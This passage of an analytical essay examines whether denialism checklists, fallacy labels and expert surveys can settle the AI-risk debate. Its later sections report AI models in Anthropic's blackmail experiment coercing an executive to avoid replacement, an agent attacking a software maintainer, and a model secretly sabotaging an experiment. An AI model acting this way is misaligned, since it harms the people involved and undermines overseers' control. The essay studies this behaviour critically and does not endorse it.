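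The signs on a denialism checklist are unlikely to be independent. Anyone who rejects a consensus will tend to rely on the minority of papers that support their view, cite the few specialists who agree with them and want more proof than the majority considers necessary. A hostile reader could easily record these as cherry-picking, fake experts and impossible expectations, even if the dissenter is honest.

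The reliability of a verdict also depends on how many signs it requires. Diethelm and McKee write that denialism uses "some or all" of their five elements "in a concerted way", but don't give a number. With the invented figures and independent signs, a rule that required all five would wrongly flag only 1 per cent of honest articles, but it would miss two-thirds of the manufactured ones. A rule that required any one sign would catch nearly all the manufactured articles but also flag 92 per cent of the honest ones. Its likelihood ratio would be about 1.08, so a positive result would raise the probability that an article was manufactured only from 20 to 21 per cent. This problem gets worse as a list grows, as Cook's did.

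### Lists drawn from known cases

The articles that made the denialism list famous provide no real figures to replace the invented ones. Diethelm and McKee took their examples from people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, creationists, the tobacco industry and opponents of climate science. They point out that each case involves an overwhelming scientific consensus. Cook illustrates his techniques almost entirely with climate denial, apart from a comparison of COVID with flu. These writers already knew who the deniers were and described how they argued.

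Collecting examples from known deniers is a reasonable way to find possible warning signs, but it can't show how well a sign distinguishes deniers from honest dissenters, because nobody counted how often honest dissenters do the same things. It also can't establish a sign's sensitivity, meaning how often deniers show it, since an example shows only that some denier has used the tactic. A doctor who examined only flu patients would notice a lot of headaches, but would also have to examine people with other illnesses to learn whether a headache helps to diagnose flu.

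Honest people probably show the signs too. In *Features of Denialism*, Novella discusses six features that the geneticist Sean B. Carroll identified, including casting doubt on the science, questioning scientists' motives and magnifying their disagreements. Novella calls them "extreme versions of reasonable positions". Doubt is essential to science, for example, and readers benefit when researchers disclose their conflicts of interest. If he is right, honest dissenters will show milder forms of most of the signs, and a sign's specificity will depend on where the scorer draws the line between mild and extreme.

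Carroll's list also includes exaggerating the potential for harm, which would fit just as well on a list of alarmist signs. Opponents of vaccination, whom Novella uses as an example, deny the evidence of safety and raise a false alarm at the same time.

The lists aimed at alarmism have the same gap. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues illustrated their telltale signs with writing they considered extreme, but didn't count how often the same signs appeared in warnings that proved correct.

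A proper test would start with articles whose origins researchers know from other evidence, such as internal company documents. They would remove the names, mix these articles with honest dissent and ask scorers who didn't know which was which to count the signs. Experiments on how accurately people and programs spot the signs don't show whether a sign is diagnostic, because a reader can identify a sign correctly without knowing how common it is among honest writers.

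### The Fallacy Fork

Logical fallacies raise a further difficulty, because the same form of argument can be good or bad. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, present it as a dilemma that they call the Fallacy Fork. It has five steps:

1. A fallacy label is supposed to identify a type of bad argument by its form, whatever the subject or context.
2. A critic can define that form strictly, so that the premises are meant to prove the conclusion or support it very strongly, or loosely, so that they are meant only to lend it some support.
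3. Under a strict definition the argument is plainly bad, but people hardly ever argue that way outside textbooks.
4. Under a loose definition the argument is common, but whether it is any good depends on facts that the definition leaves out.
5. Either way, the label doesn't do what it is supposed to do in real arguments.

The main example is *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the inference that one event caused another because it came first. Someone with a cold takes a homeopathic pill, feels better three days later and concludes that homeopathy works. Someone else eats a mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. Both arguments have the same form, but the second is quite sensible.

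Background knowledge separates the two cases. Mushrooms can contain toxins that cause nausea, whereas homeopathic dilutions have no plausible way of curing a cold. It also matters how likely the outcome was anyway. If the person who ate the mushroom is prone to airsickness and is on a plane that has just taken off, the mushroom is less likely to be the cause. The definition of the fallacy includes none of this. Boudry and colleagues add that it may be rational to avoid that kind of mushroom even on weak evidence, since another bite could be dangerous.

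They treat the *ad hominem*, an attack on the arguer instead of the argument, in the same way. Many people would say that belonging to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is a reason to be suspicious of a person's case against climate change, though hardly anyone claims that it proves the case is rubbish. That suspicion is reasonable, and courts accept a similar argument when a lawyer points out that a witness shares an interest with the defendant.

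Another of the paper's examples is the psychologist Daryl Bem, who published data that supposedly showed psychic abilities. Many sceptics distrusted the results from the start because Bem was known to sympathise with the paranormal, and later attempts to replicate the results failed. The suspicion was sound, but one success doesn't show how often such suspicions are right, so the paper has the same weakness here as the checklists.

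A strictly defined fallacy has very low sensitivity as a warning sign, because so few bad arguments fit the definition. Loosening the definition lowers its specificity, because many good arguments then fit it too, and this makes the label easy to abuse. Boudry and colleagues note that people who deny climate change accuse scientists of the post hoc fallacy for attributing warming to carbon emissions, and of an appeal to popularity for citing expert consensus.

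Their treatment of the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence as a reason to reject a claim, bears more directly on AI. They say its strength depends on how likely we would be to find evidence if the claim were true. If satanic cults were sacrificing babies, somebody would have found bodies or noticed missing infants, so the absence of both is strong evidence against the story. Gaps in the fossil record are weak evidence against evolution because fossils rarely form. By the same reasoning, the absence of any past AI catastrophe is weak evidence against a theory that predicts one only from much more capable systems. It would be stronger evidence against a theory that predicted one by now.

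The fork is a weaker objection to warning signs that aren't forms of inference. Whether a company secretly paid a scientist or a writer misquoted an opponent is a question of fact. Boudry (2017) says the only way to settle whether something is a straw man is to check what the opponent actually said. Readers can check the Issues & Insights editorial this way because it prints both Coxon's wording and its own harsher version.

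### Novella's reply and Boudry's answer

Novella replied in *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?* (2017). He accepted that the fork exists but accused Boudry of a "false continuum", the mistake of denying a difference between the two ends of a spectrum because no sharp line separates them. People vary smoothly in height, for example, yet some are clearly tall.

Novella also disputed that clear fallacies are rare. In his experience, bad arguments mostly fall in a "sweet spot", where the speaker has qualified them enough to seem reasonable but not enough to make them sound. His examples were people who think acupuncture worked because they felt better afterwards, and people who can't identify a light in the sky and conclude that it is an alien spacecraft. He still advised readers to use fallacy labels mainly to check their own thinking, since a motivated critic can make almost any argument look like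 a fallacy.

Boudry answered Novella and several readers of the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer* in *Playing Fallacy “Gotcha!”* in January 2018. He said he hadn't denied the difference between fallacies and sound arguments. He objected that textbooks define fallacies very clearly, while people who look at real arguments find mostly unclear cases. He was happy to keep the word "pseudoscience", because homeopathy, astrology and creationism are clear cases of it.

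Boudry also pointed out that his critics had accused his article of four fallacies, often without explaining how it committed them. One reader listed the link between asbestos and cancer as an example of the post hoc fallacy. Asbestos does cause cancer, so this was a false positive from someone defending the labels.

Boudry was less fair when he complained that nobody had offered real examples, because Novella had named a regular commenter on his blog who kept repeating the same straw man about evolution. But neither of them counted arguments. Novella relied on years of arguing with believers in the paranormal, and Boudry on his own search for clear cases. If Novella's sweet spot is large, some fallacy labels could have a likelihood ratio well above 1, but finding out would require a count of good and bad arguments.

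### What remains of the labels

Other philosophers have tried to defend the labels by limiting how they are used. Aikin (2016), in *A (Modest) Defense of Fallacy Theory*, concedes that "vanishingly few" real arguments take the textbook form. He argues that a charge of fallacy can still be useful as an opening question, which the speaker may answer by supplying missing evidence or clarifying a connection. This is nearly the opposite of Diethelm and McKee's advice to expose the opponent's tactics. Aikin's approach does much less harm when the accuser is mistaken, because the speaker gets a chance to reply.

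Hinton and Wagemans (2025), in *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory*, attribute the problem to names that both describe and condemn an argument. They warn that analysts are likely to choose a label based on where they already think the argument is faulty. They propose identifying the type of argument in neutral terms first, then judging it by separate criteria. This wouldn't remove bias, but it would let a second reader see at which step the disagreement began.

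Boudry returned to the subject in *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion and excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He recalls asking his students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They began to see fallacies everywhere and stopped engaging with the arguments, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. When he tried the exercise himself, he mostly found none. He concludes that teaching fallacies can be "actively harmful". He now illustrates a reasonable *ad hominem* with a researcher whose antidepressant study was funded by the drug's manufacturer. He considers the funding a reason for caution but not for rejecting the results.

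In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist*, Boudry concedes that the prosecutor's fallacy is real and common in courts. The fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. Users of a checklist can make a similar mistake. In the invented example, 80 per cent of manufactured articles contain the sign, but an article that contains the sign has only a 33 per cent chance of being manufactured.

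Boudry also admits that leaning too heavily on personal attacks "can signal weakness". He is relieved when critics attack his character, because he assumes they would have attacked any glaring flaw they found in his argument. His reasoning implies that *ad hominem* attacks are more common in weak replies than in strong ones, which means they have a likelihood ratio above 1 as a sign of weakness. His example supports one reader's suggestion that fallacies could serve as "risk signals" to be examined before anyone reaches a verdict.

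Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education who kept teaching about fallacies, works in much the same way. His students look for signs of a fallacy, reconstruct the reasoning to see whether the fallacy is there, and then show why the reasoning fails. He tells them that if they name the fallacy in their response, they are doing it wrong.

### West's objection to the denialism frame

Andy West wrote the most detailed criticism of Diethelm and McKee's list. His essay appeared in April 2016 on the blog of Judith Curry, a climate scientist known for her scepticism about mainstream climate science. By Boudry's reasoning, it is fair to check West's remarks about the climate carefully because of where they appeared. But most of his objections are about method, and readers can judge those without taking a side on global warming.

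West, in *The Denialism Frame*, calls the concept of denialism "inadequately testable". He argues that conspiracy theories, fallacies and cherry-picking occur on both sides of any long public dispute. If a religious group opposes a scientific finding and a political party supports the group, the party's rivals will defend the finding with their usual partisan tactics, so some of the arguments for a correct conclusion will be bad. This is plausible, but the signs could still be more common on one side, and then they would help to tell the sides apart, just as fever helps with diagnosis even though it occurs in many illnesses. West gives no counts, so we don't know how often the signs occur on one side relative to the other.

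West also objects that Diethelm and McKee never established a cause. They attribute denialism to greed, ideology, faith and eccentricity in a single paragraph, and West thinks such different motives would produce different behaviour. That may be a good reason to doubt that denialism is one phenomenon, but it doesn't make the list untestable, because doctors can use a symptom before they understand its cause. When the Hoofnagles reissued their founding essay in 2022, they added a postscript on how scientists have "adopted and tested" their framework, including in campaigns against climate and vaccine misinformation. But a campaign can work well even if no one has measured how often honest dissenters use the listed tactics.

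West's objection about knowledge is harder to answer. A scorer has to know the field well to recognise cherry-picking or a false expert, and in a polarised field the people who know it best tend to have taken a side. The scorer must already know who is right, which is what the list was supposed to show. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann also ask for reliable criteria before anyone dismisses dissent.

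This problem is worse for some signs than for others. A reader needs little medical knowledge to follow a document showing that a tobacco company concealed its payments. Diethelm and McKee also credit the Cochrane Collaboration, which promotes systematic reviews of medical research, with making selective citation easier to detect. A systematic review gathers the relevant studies by a stated method, so an outsider can see what a writer has left out. Research on AI catastrophe has far fewer reviews of this kind.

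Finally, West argues that the right standard of proof is often clear only in retrospect. The case for evolution looks overwhelming now, but he doubts that the right standard was obvious ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He is less convincing on second-hand smoke, where he cites experts who criticised Diethelm and McKee and asks how a novice could know whom to believe. Almost any settled question has critics, so their existence alone is weak evidence of how strong the case is. Experts can also recognise an unreasonable standard at the time. Philip Morris eventually scaled back its campaign for a stricter threshold in epidemiology because, according to Diethelm and McKee, no epidemiological body would agree to it.

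West's point applies more strongly to AI. Epidemiologists had long experience of judging evidence about disease when Philip Morris proposed its rule, but nobody has comparable experience of judging whether a future system will escape human control. A sceptic who asks for more evidence may be making an impossible demand or a reasonable one, and we can't tell which from the tobacco cases.

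## Consensus and expertise, which the denialism list assumes

A risk sceptic accused of denialism can answer with a short argument:

1. Denialism is the rejection of a claim on which a scientific consensus exists.
2. No scientific consensus exists that AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. Therefore, people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe are not denialists.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an accuser has to reject at least one of them.

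Diethelm and McKee's definition makes the first premise true. However, the Hoofnagles also accepted overwhelming evidence in place of a consensus, and the history of tobacco gives their wider definition some support. Cigarette companies were organising doubt about lung cancer in the 1950s, years before the US Surgeon General officially judged smoking harmful in a 1964 report. Such doubt can delay a consensus, so it would be odd if nobody could object to it until a consensus had formed. Some writers have therefore proposed criteria for bad dissent that don't depend on consensus. But the wider definition is little help to an accuser in the AI dispute, because the two sides also disagree about whether the evidence for a catastrophe is overwhelming.

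### Four claims about AI risk

The premise that no consensus exists is harder to judge, because "AI risk" covers several claims with very different support:

- Current AI systems cause harm.
- AI agents have done things that the people running them didn't authorise.
- People could lose control of advanced AI.
- Advanced AI will probably cause human extinction.

Few AI researchers seem to think the technology is harmless. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of them what worried them about AI, and only 1.4 per cent of the replies said nothing did. Some of the most common worries, such as misinformation and malicious use, concern things people already do with AI. Agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is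 Moving Too Fast*, so the claim about agents doesn't need a survey to support it.

The claims about extinction and loss of control are predictions, so anyone looking for a consensus on them has to ask researchers what they expect.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (about 15 per cent) replied.

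O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a larger survey in March 2026, using answers collected in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4 per cent. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, gives the same rate in *FAQ*. The 7.6 per cent response rate that O'Donovan and colleagues give includes everyone who started the questionnaire. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey of 111 AI experts about arguments for and against AI safety.

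| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues | Probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | Median 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Existential risk 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0% |
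| Field | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |

These results are compatible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, believe that colleagues should be concerned about it, and still worry most about misinformation. The London team overstated its results in an article by Karanam headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, because a question about people's single greatest worry can't show that they have no others.

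The 3.4 per cent figure also depends on the team's decision to put "alignment and control", "safety" and "disempowerment" in separate categories from existential risk. Together the four categories still cover only a small minority of replies, at most 10 per cent, and fewer if some replies received more than one code.

The AI Impacts survey produced a higher median probability for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI in general. The first can't be more probable, because it is only one way the second could happen. Different, randomly chosen respondents answered the two questions, and the wording probably affected their answers. Grace acknowledges that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

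Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence against self-selection, because someone who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to have responded in order to promote it.

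It's a weaker reply to Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Someone who has never thought about extinction but has to enter a probability may choose 5 per cent because it sounds low. Dietterich's refusal also shows that some sceptics opt out of such surveys.

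More recent figures suggest growing concern. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, over half of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10 per cent or more. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. However, a researcher could favour that policy out of concern about unemployment or misinformation rather than extinction. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

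Individual experts still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton gives 10 to 20 per cent and Yoshua Bengio 20 per cent. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the same technology. Some of the spread comes from different definitions of catastrophe, but these can hardly explain a factor of about ten thousand.

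Part of the disagreement is about what AI will become. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51 per cent of researchers thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, while 24 per cent disagreed. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent versus 1 per cent) and less likely to name hype.

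### The comparison with climate science

Surveys of climate scientists look very different. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey that asked earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. About 31 per cent of those contacted responded, and 82 per cent of the 3,146 respondents said yes. Among the 77 climate specialists who published most actively on the subject, 75 said yes. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues reviewed almost 12,000 abstracts and found that 97 per cent of those that took a position on the cause of warming endorsed the human explanation.

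Surveys of AI researchers show nothing close to this level of agreement on extinction. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the climate scientists were explaining warming that thermometers had already recorded, whereas the AI researchers were estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The claim that current AI systems cause harm is the closest equivalent of human-caused warming. Extinction by AI is closest to extinction by climate change, which a person can doubt while accepting all of mainstream climate science.

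A median of 5 per cent also means that at least half of the respondents considered extinction or permanent disempowerment very unlikely. If majority opinion settled the matter, those who think extinction is almost certain, including Yampolskiy, would be the furthest outside it. The survey doesn't show that he is a denialist either, because rough guesses aren't established knowledge.

### Consensus among safety researchers

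Yampolskiy writes that there is broad consensus "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it" that devoting resources to making AI safe is important. He cites as evidence open letters with thousands of signatures and the formation of industry coalitions. Someone could agree that this work is important while thinking a catastrophe unlikely.

Others have made similar claims since. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) opens with "Experts agree". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatures show that many well-informed people are worried, which is important evidence against the claim that only outsiders are. They can't show a consensus, because the list omits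 people who read the statement and disagreed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. Part of its evidence is that 38 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Many of the 62 per cent who gave a lower figure may still consider the threat significant, since a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be alarming, but the survey figure doesn't show that they do.

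Even supporters of international limits on AI disagree about this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts what the risks are and how best to address them, and predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". It also predicts that views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

Agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence than agreement among scientists in general, because someone who finds the danger implausible is unlikely to spend a career studying it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of this kind of self-selection, from a survey of an audience at Harvard University. Before the event began, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, roughly three times the average among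 AI researchers in 2023. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but people who are already worried are also more likely to attend such an event.

Selection probably works in the opposite direction among people who build AI. A student who believes that advanced AI will kill everyone has a strong reason to choose other work, although some take jobs at AI companies to make the systems safer. Selection makes agreement within either group weaker evidence for outsiders than it seems, but it doesn't prove either group wrong.

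Some people who take the risk seriously object to calling doubters "deniers", because the word treats an open question as settled. They point out that climate science rests on an enormous number of measurements, while the direct evidence about dangerous AI rests on far fewer observations, so someone who starts out sceptical can remain so without ignoring the evidence. The usual reply is that the accuser only needs to show that advanced AI poses some risk, not that disaster is certain, and that denying any risk is unreasonable. That reply is sound, but it leaves very few deniers, since even LeCun's reported estimate of the risk isn't zero. It's hard for an accuser to find a claim that has wide agreement but that many people still reject.

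### Fake experts and wrong experts

The dispute over consensus also affects the "fake experts" sign. Diethelm and McKee use the term for supposed experts who contradict established knowledge, but there is little established knowledge about superintelligence. Cook's version requires agreement about which qualifications matter.

Yampolskiy thinks the relevant expertise is in AI safety. He compares AI researchers who comment on safety to a cement expert asked where to put a building's emergency exits, and notes that people consult oncologists about cancer and ignore lawyers' opinions. The distinction is reasonable, because someone who has spent years improving image recognition may never have studied how an AI system could escape control. But an oncologist has a record that outsiders can check by seeing whether patients recover, and investigators can check after a fire whether people got out.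 Safety researchers can build a similar record with current systems, but nobody has one with superintelligence.

The rule would also exclude some of the strongest authorities on the risk proponents' side. Yampolskiy includes neural networks among the specialities that don't make a researcher an expert on safety, and Hinton and Bengio are famous for their work on neural networks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* introduces Bengio's warning by mentioning the Turing Award and Bengio's citation count. Bengio has since turned to safety research, but the award was for work on neural networks.

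Sceptics apply the opposite rule when they complain that leading safety researchers don't write code. Yampolskiy replies that a person needn't work in a laboratory to understand the danger of a bioweapon pandemic. The reply is fair, but it weakens his case for discounting the psychologists and web developers he calls non-experts.

Field's survey gives Yampolskiy's rule some support. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people concerned, as Yampolskiy would expect, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read about them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, and 111 people is a small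 sample.

Other specialists should also be heard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes respondents as very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Most of them would be non-experts by Yampolskiy's standard, but they know about sabotage, accidents and the behaviour of rival governments, all of which could affect whether people keep control of AI.

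O'Donovan and colleagues doubt that anyone has special knowledge of AI's future. They criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they did, and cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away. If they are right, a researcher who gives a confident probability of extinction is going beyond their expertise, whether the number is high or low. Grace's more modest defence is that, even if the estimates are poor, the survey disproves the often-repeated claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

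### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In 2016 two sides in this dispute drew opposite conclusions from the same experts. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was tired of alarming news coverage, much of it inspired by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He considered Bostrom's surveys of expert opinion unrepresentative and arranged for the AAAI to poll its 193 fellows, whom it honours for lasting contributions to the field. The AAAI gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied.

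| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 per cent of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article's headline was "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity".

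Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that the poll had asked about dates and not mentioned danger. Russell was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known advocates of AI safety among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and he thought other experts' median dates gave too little weight to late arrival. Dafoe and Russell also observed that the poll would equally have supported a headline that 75 per cent of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

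They were right about the main point. The poll was good evidence that few fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years, but it couldn't support a headline about whether fellows considered it a threat. Their alternative headline fits the table better, although expecting something to happen isn't quite the same as thinking it inevitable. Like Etzioni's figures, it doesn't address danger.

Etzioni would be hard to classify as a fake expert. He had led a major AI institute, and Yampolskiy, who cites him as a sceptic, also calls him an early leader in AI safety. His mistake was inferring the headline from the poll, and readers could find it by comparing the poll's question with his conclusion, without deciding whose credentials were better.

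The fellows' forecast may also turn out to be wrong. Distinguished experts can largely agree about the future of their own field and still predict it poorly. The fellows' 25 years would end in 2041, but Shengjia Zhao, a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote in a comment on it in July 2026 that the leading companies were already "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

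### Where the denialism list can be applied

Diethelm and McKee's list can apply to someone who uses the tactics it describes to deny that current AI systems cause harm, or that agents have intruded on other organisations' computers. Those facts are well enough established for the comparison with tobacco to make sense. But someone who considers the harms small, or the intrusions unimportant, isn't necessarily a denialist.

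The denialism list applies, at most, to the claim that humans could never lose control of AI. Someone who thinks this improbable, or expects engineers to prevent it, is taking a position within a real scientific disagreement. The list doesn't apply to doubts about whether extinction is likely, because most researchers in the 2023 survey shared those doubts.

The state of expert opinion is itself a fact that people can deny. Sceptics contradict several surveys if they still say that no serious AI researcher fears extinction, and so do risk proponents if they say that AI researchers agree extinction is likely.

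## Cherry-picking

Cherry-picking means choosing evidence of any kind, not just scientific papers, by the conclusion it supports. A clear example is the argument that global warming stopped in 1998, which the Australian geologist Bob Carter made in the *Daily Telegraph* in 2006. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally hot, so the years just after it were bound to show little warming by comparison. The conclusion depends on the choice of starting year. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calculated that the world had warmed by 0.05°C per decade in the 15 years from 1998, but by 0.14°C per decade in the 15 years from 1996.

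### One case or a rate

Presenting a single striking case isn't necessarily cherry-picking, because one case is enough to prove that something can happen. If a company says its AI system never blackmails anyone, one genuine instance refutes that claim, however long it took to find. A claim about how often something happens also needs the number of occasions on which it could have happened, as a denominator.

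Safety testers look for the worst case on purpose, much as engineers load a beam until it breaks. This is legitimate if they describe the conditions, but the search doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. If a model misbehaved at random in 1 per cent of runs, a tester who tried 300 times would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. To estimate the rate, the tester has to settle on a scenario, run it again many times and count every result. Someone who presents the worst case as typical, or leaves out results that bear on the claim, is cherry-picking.

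### The blackmail test

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, drew the best-known charge of cherry-picking against risk proponents. It tested AI models in the role of an email agent at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the model was also told to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs.

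David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called the AI blackmail study irresponsible. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he says the researchers had to revise the prompt "over 200 times" to get a "headline-grabbing result", and that blackmail was "really the only logical result" in the situation they set up. He also says that the model was following instructions, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

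The researchers had reported much of this themselves. Anthropic wrote that the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off other options, for example by implying that honest persuasion had failed and that the rest of the board was unreachable. The lead author, Aengus Lynch, spoke of "hundreds of prompts", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

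Sacks may be right about the headlines too. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" when describing the risk to policymakers. That is a reason to check the work carefully, but it doesn't show the results are wrong.

In the remarks that Fox Business reports, Sacks doesn't mention that the researchers ran the finished scenario on 16 models from several companies, 100 times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In a control version, with no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

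His claim that the model was following instructions is also doubtful. Even when the researchers directly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still resorted to blackmail in 37 per cent of runs, down from 96 per cent without that instruction. Blackmail was also not the only logical result, since a model could accept its replacement. Under the main prompt, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone.

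A useful test of the charge is whether the researchers decided what evidence to count before they saw the results. For the two Claude models they didn't. They kept changing the prompts until those models misbehaved, so the 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 is partly a result of that search. The researchers say they didn't tune the prompts to other companies' models, and Lynch said he was "shocked" that the prompts worked on them. Those rates are good evidence of what the models did in this scenario, but they don't show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary office work, because the researchers picked the scenario for its results.

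The scenario's wording greatly affects the model's behavior. When one critic rewrote the scenario to resemble a real change of software supplier, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only 1 of 30 runs, although it still tried to obstruct its replacement in about half. In one version of the rewrite, the obstruction disappeared when the critic removed instructions telling the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

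Anthropic's presentation was selective in one respect. The chart near the top of its article shows five models, all with blackmail rates of about 80 per cent or more, while the full chart further down includes four models at 15 per cent or less. Anthropic hid nothing, but the first chart can easily mislead. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay defending the study, wrongly puts every model above 80 per cent.

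The essay's main argument doesn't depend on that mistake. It argues that contrived scenarios can show that a behaviour exists and what triggers it, without claiming that the behaviour is typical. It also proposes measuring how long people take to elicit blackmail from a model. Under that proposal, researchers would report the 200 revisions as a finding about how hard the behaviour is to produce.

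Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no instances of such behaviour in real use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that comes close. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This was coercion but not blackmail, so it weakens Sacks's point without refuting it.

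Lynch and colleagues openly state that they also searched for new failures in simulations. After finding one, they ran the scenario 20 times on each model. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI experiment to which it had objected. They caution that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. A model that misbehaves 10 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-eight chance of not misbehaving in any of 20 runs.

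### "Lessons from a Chimp"

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise the whole field of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people didn't intend. They compare the field to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

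Attempts to teach apes sign language produced some memorable anecdotes. The chimpanzee Washoe, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But the researchers noted the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. One of Nim's "sentences" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

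Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of hypotheses and control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated interpretation. Their examples are specific:

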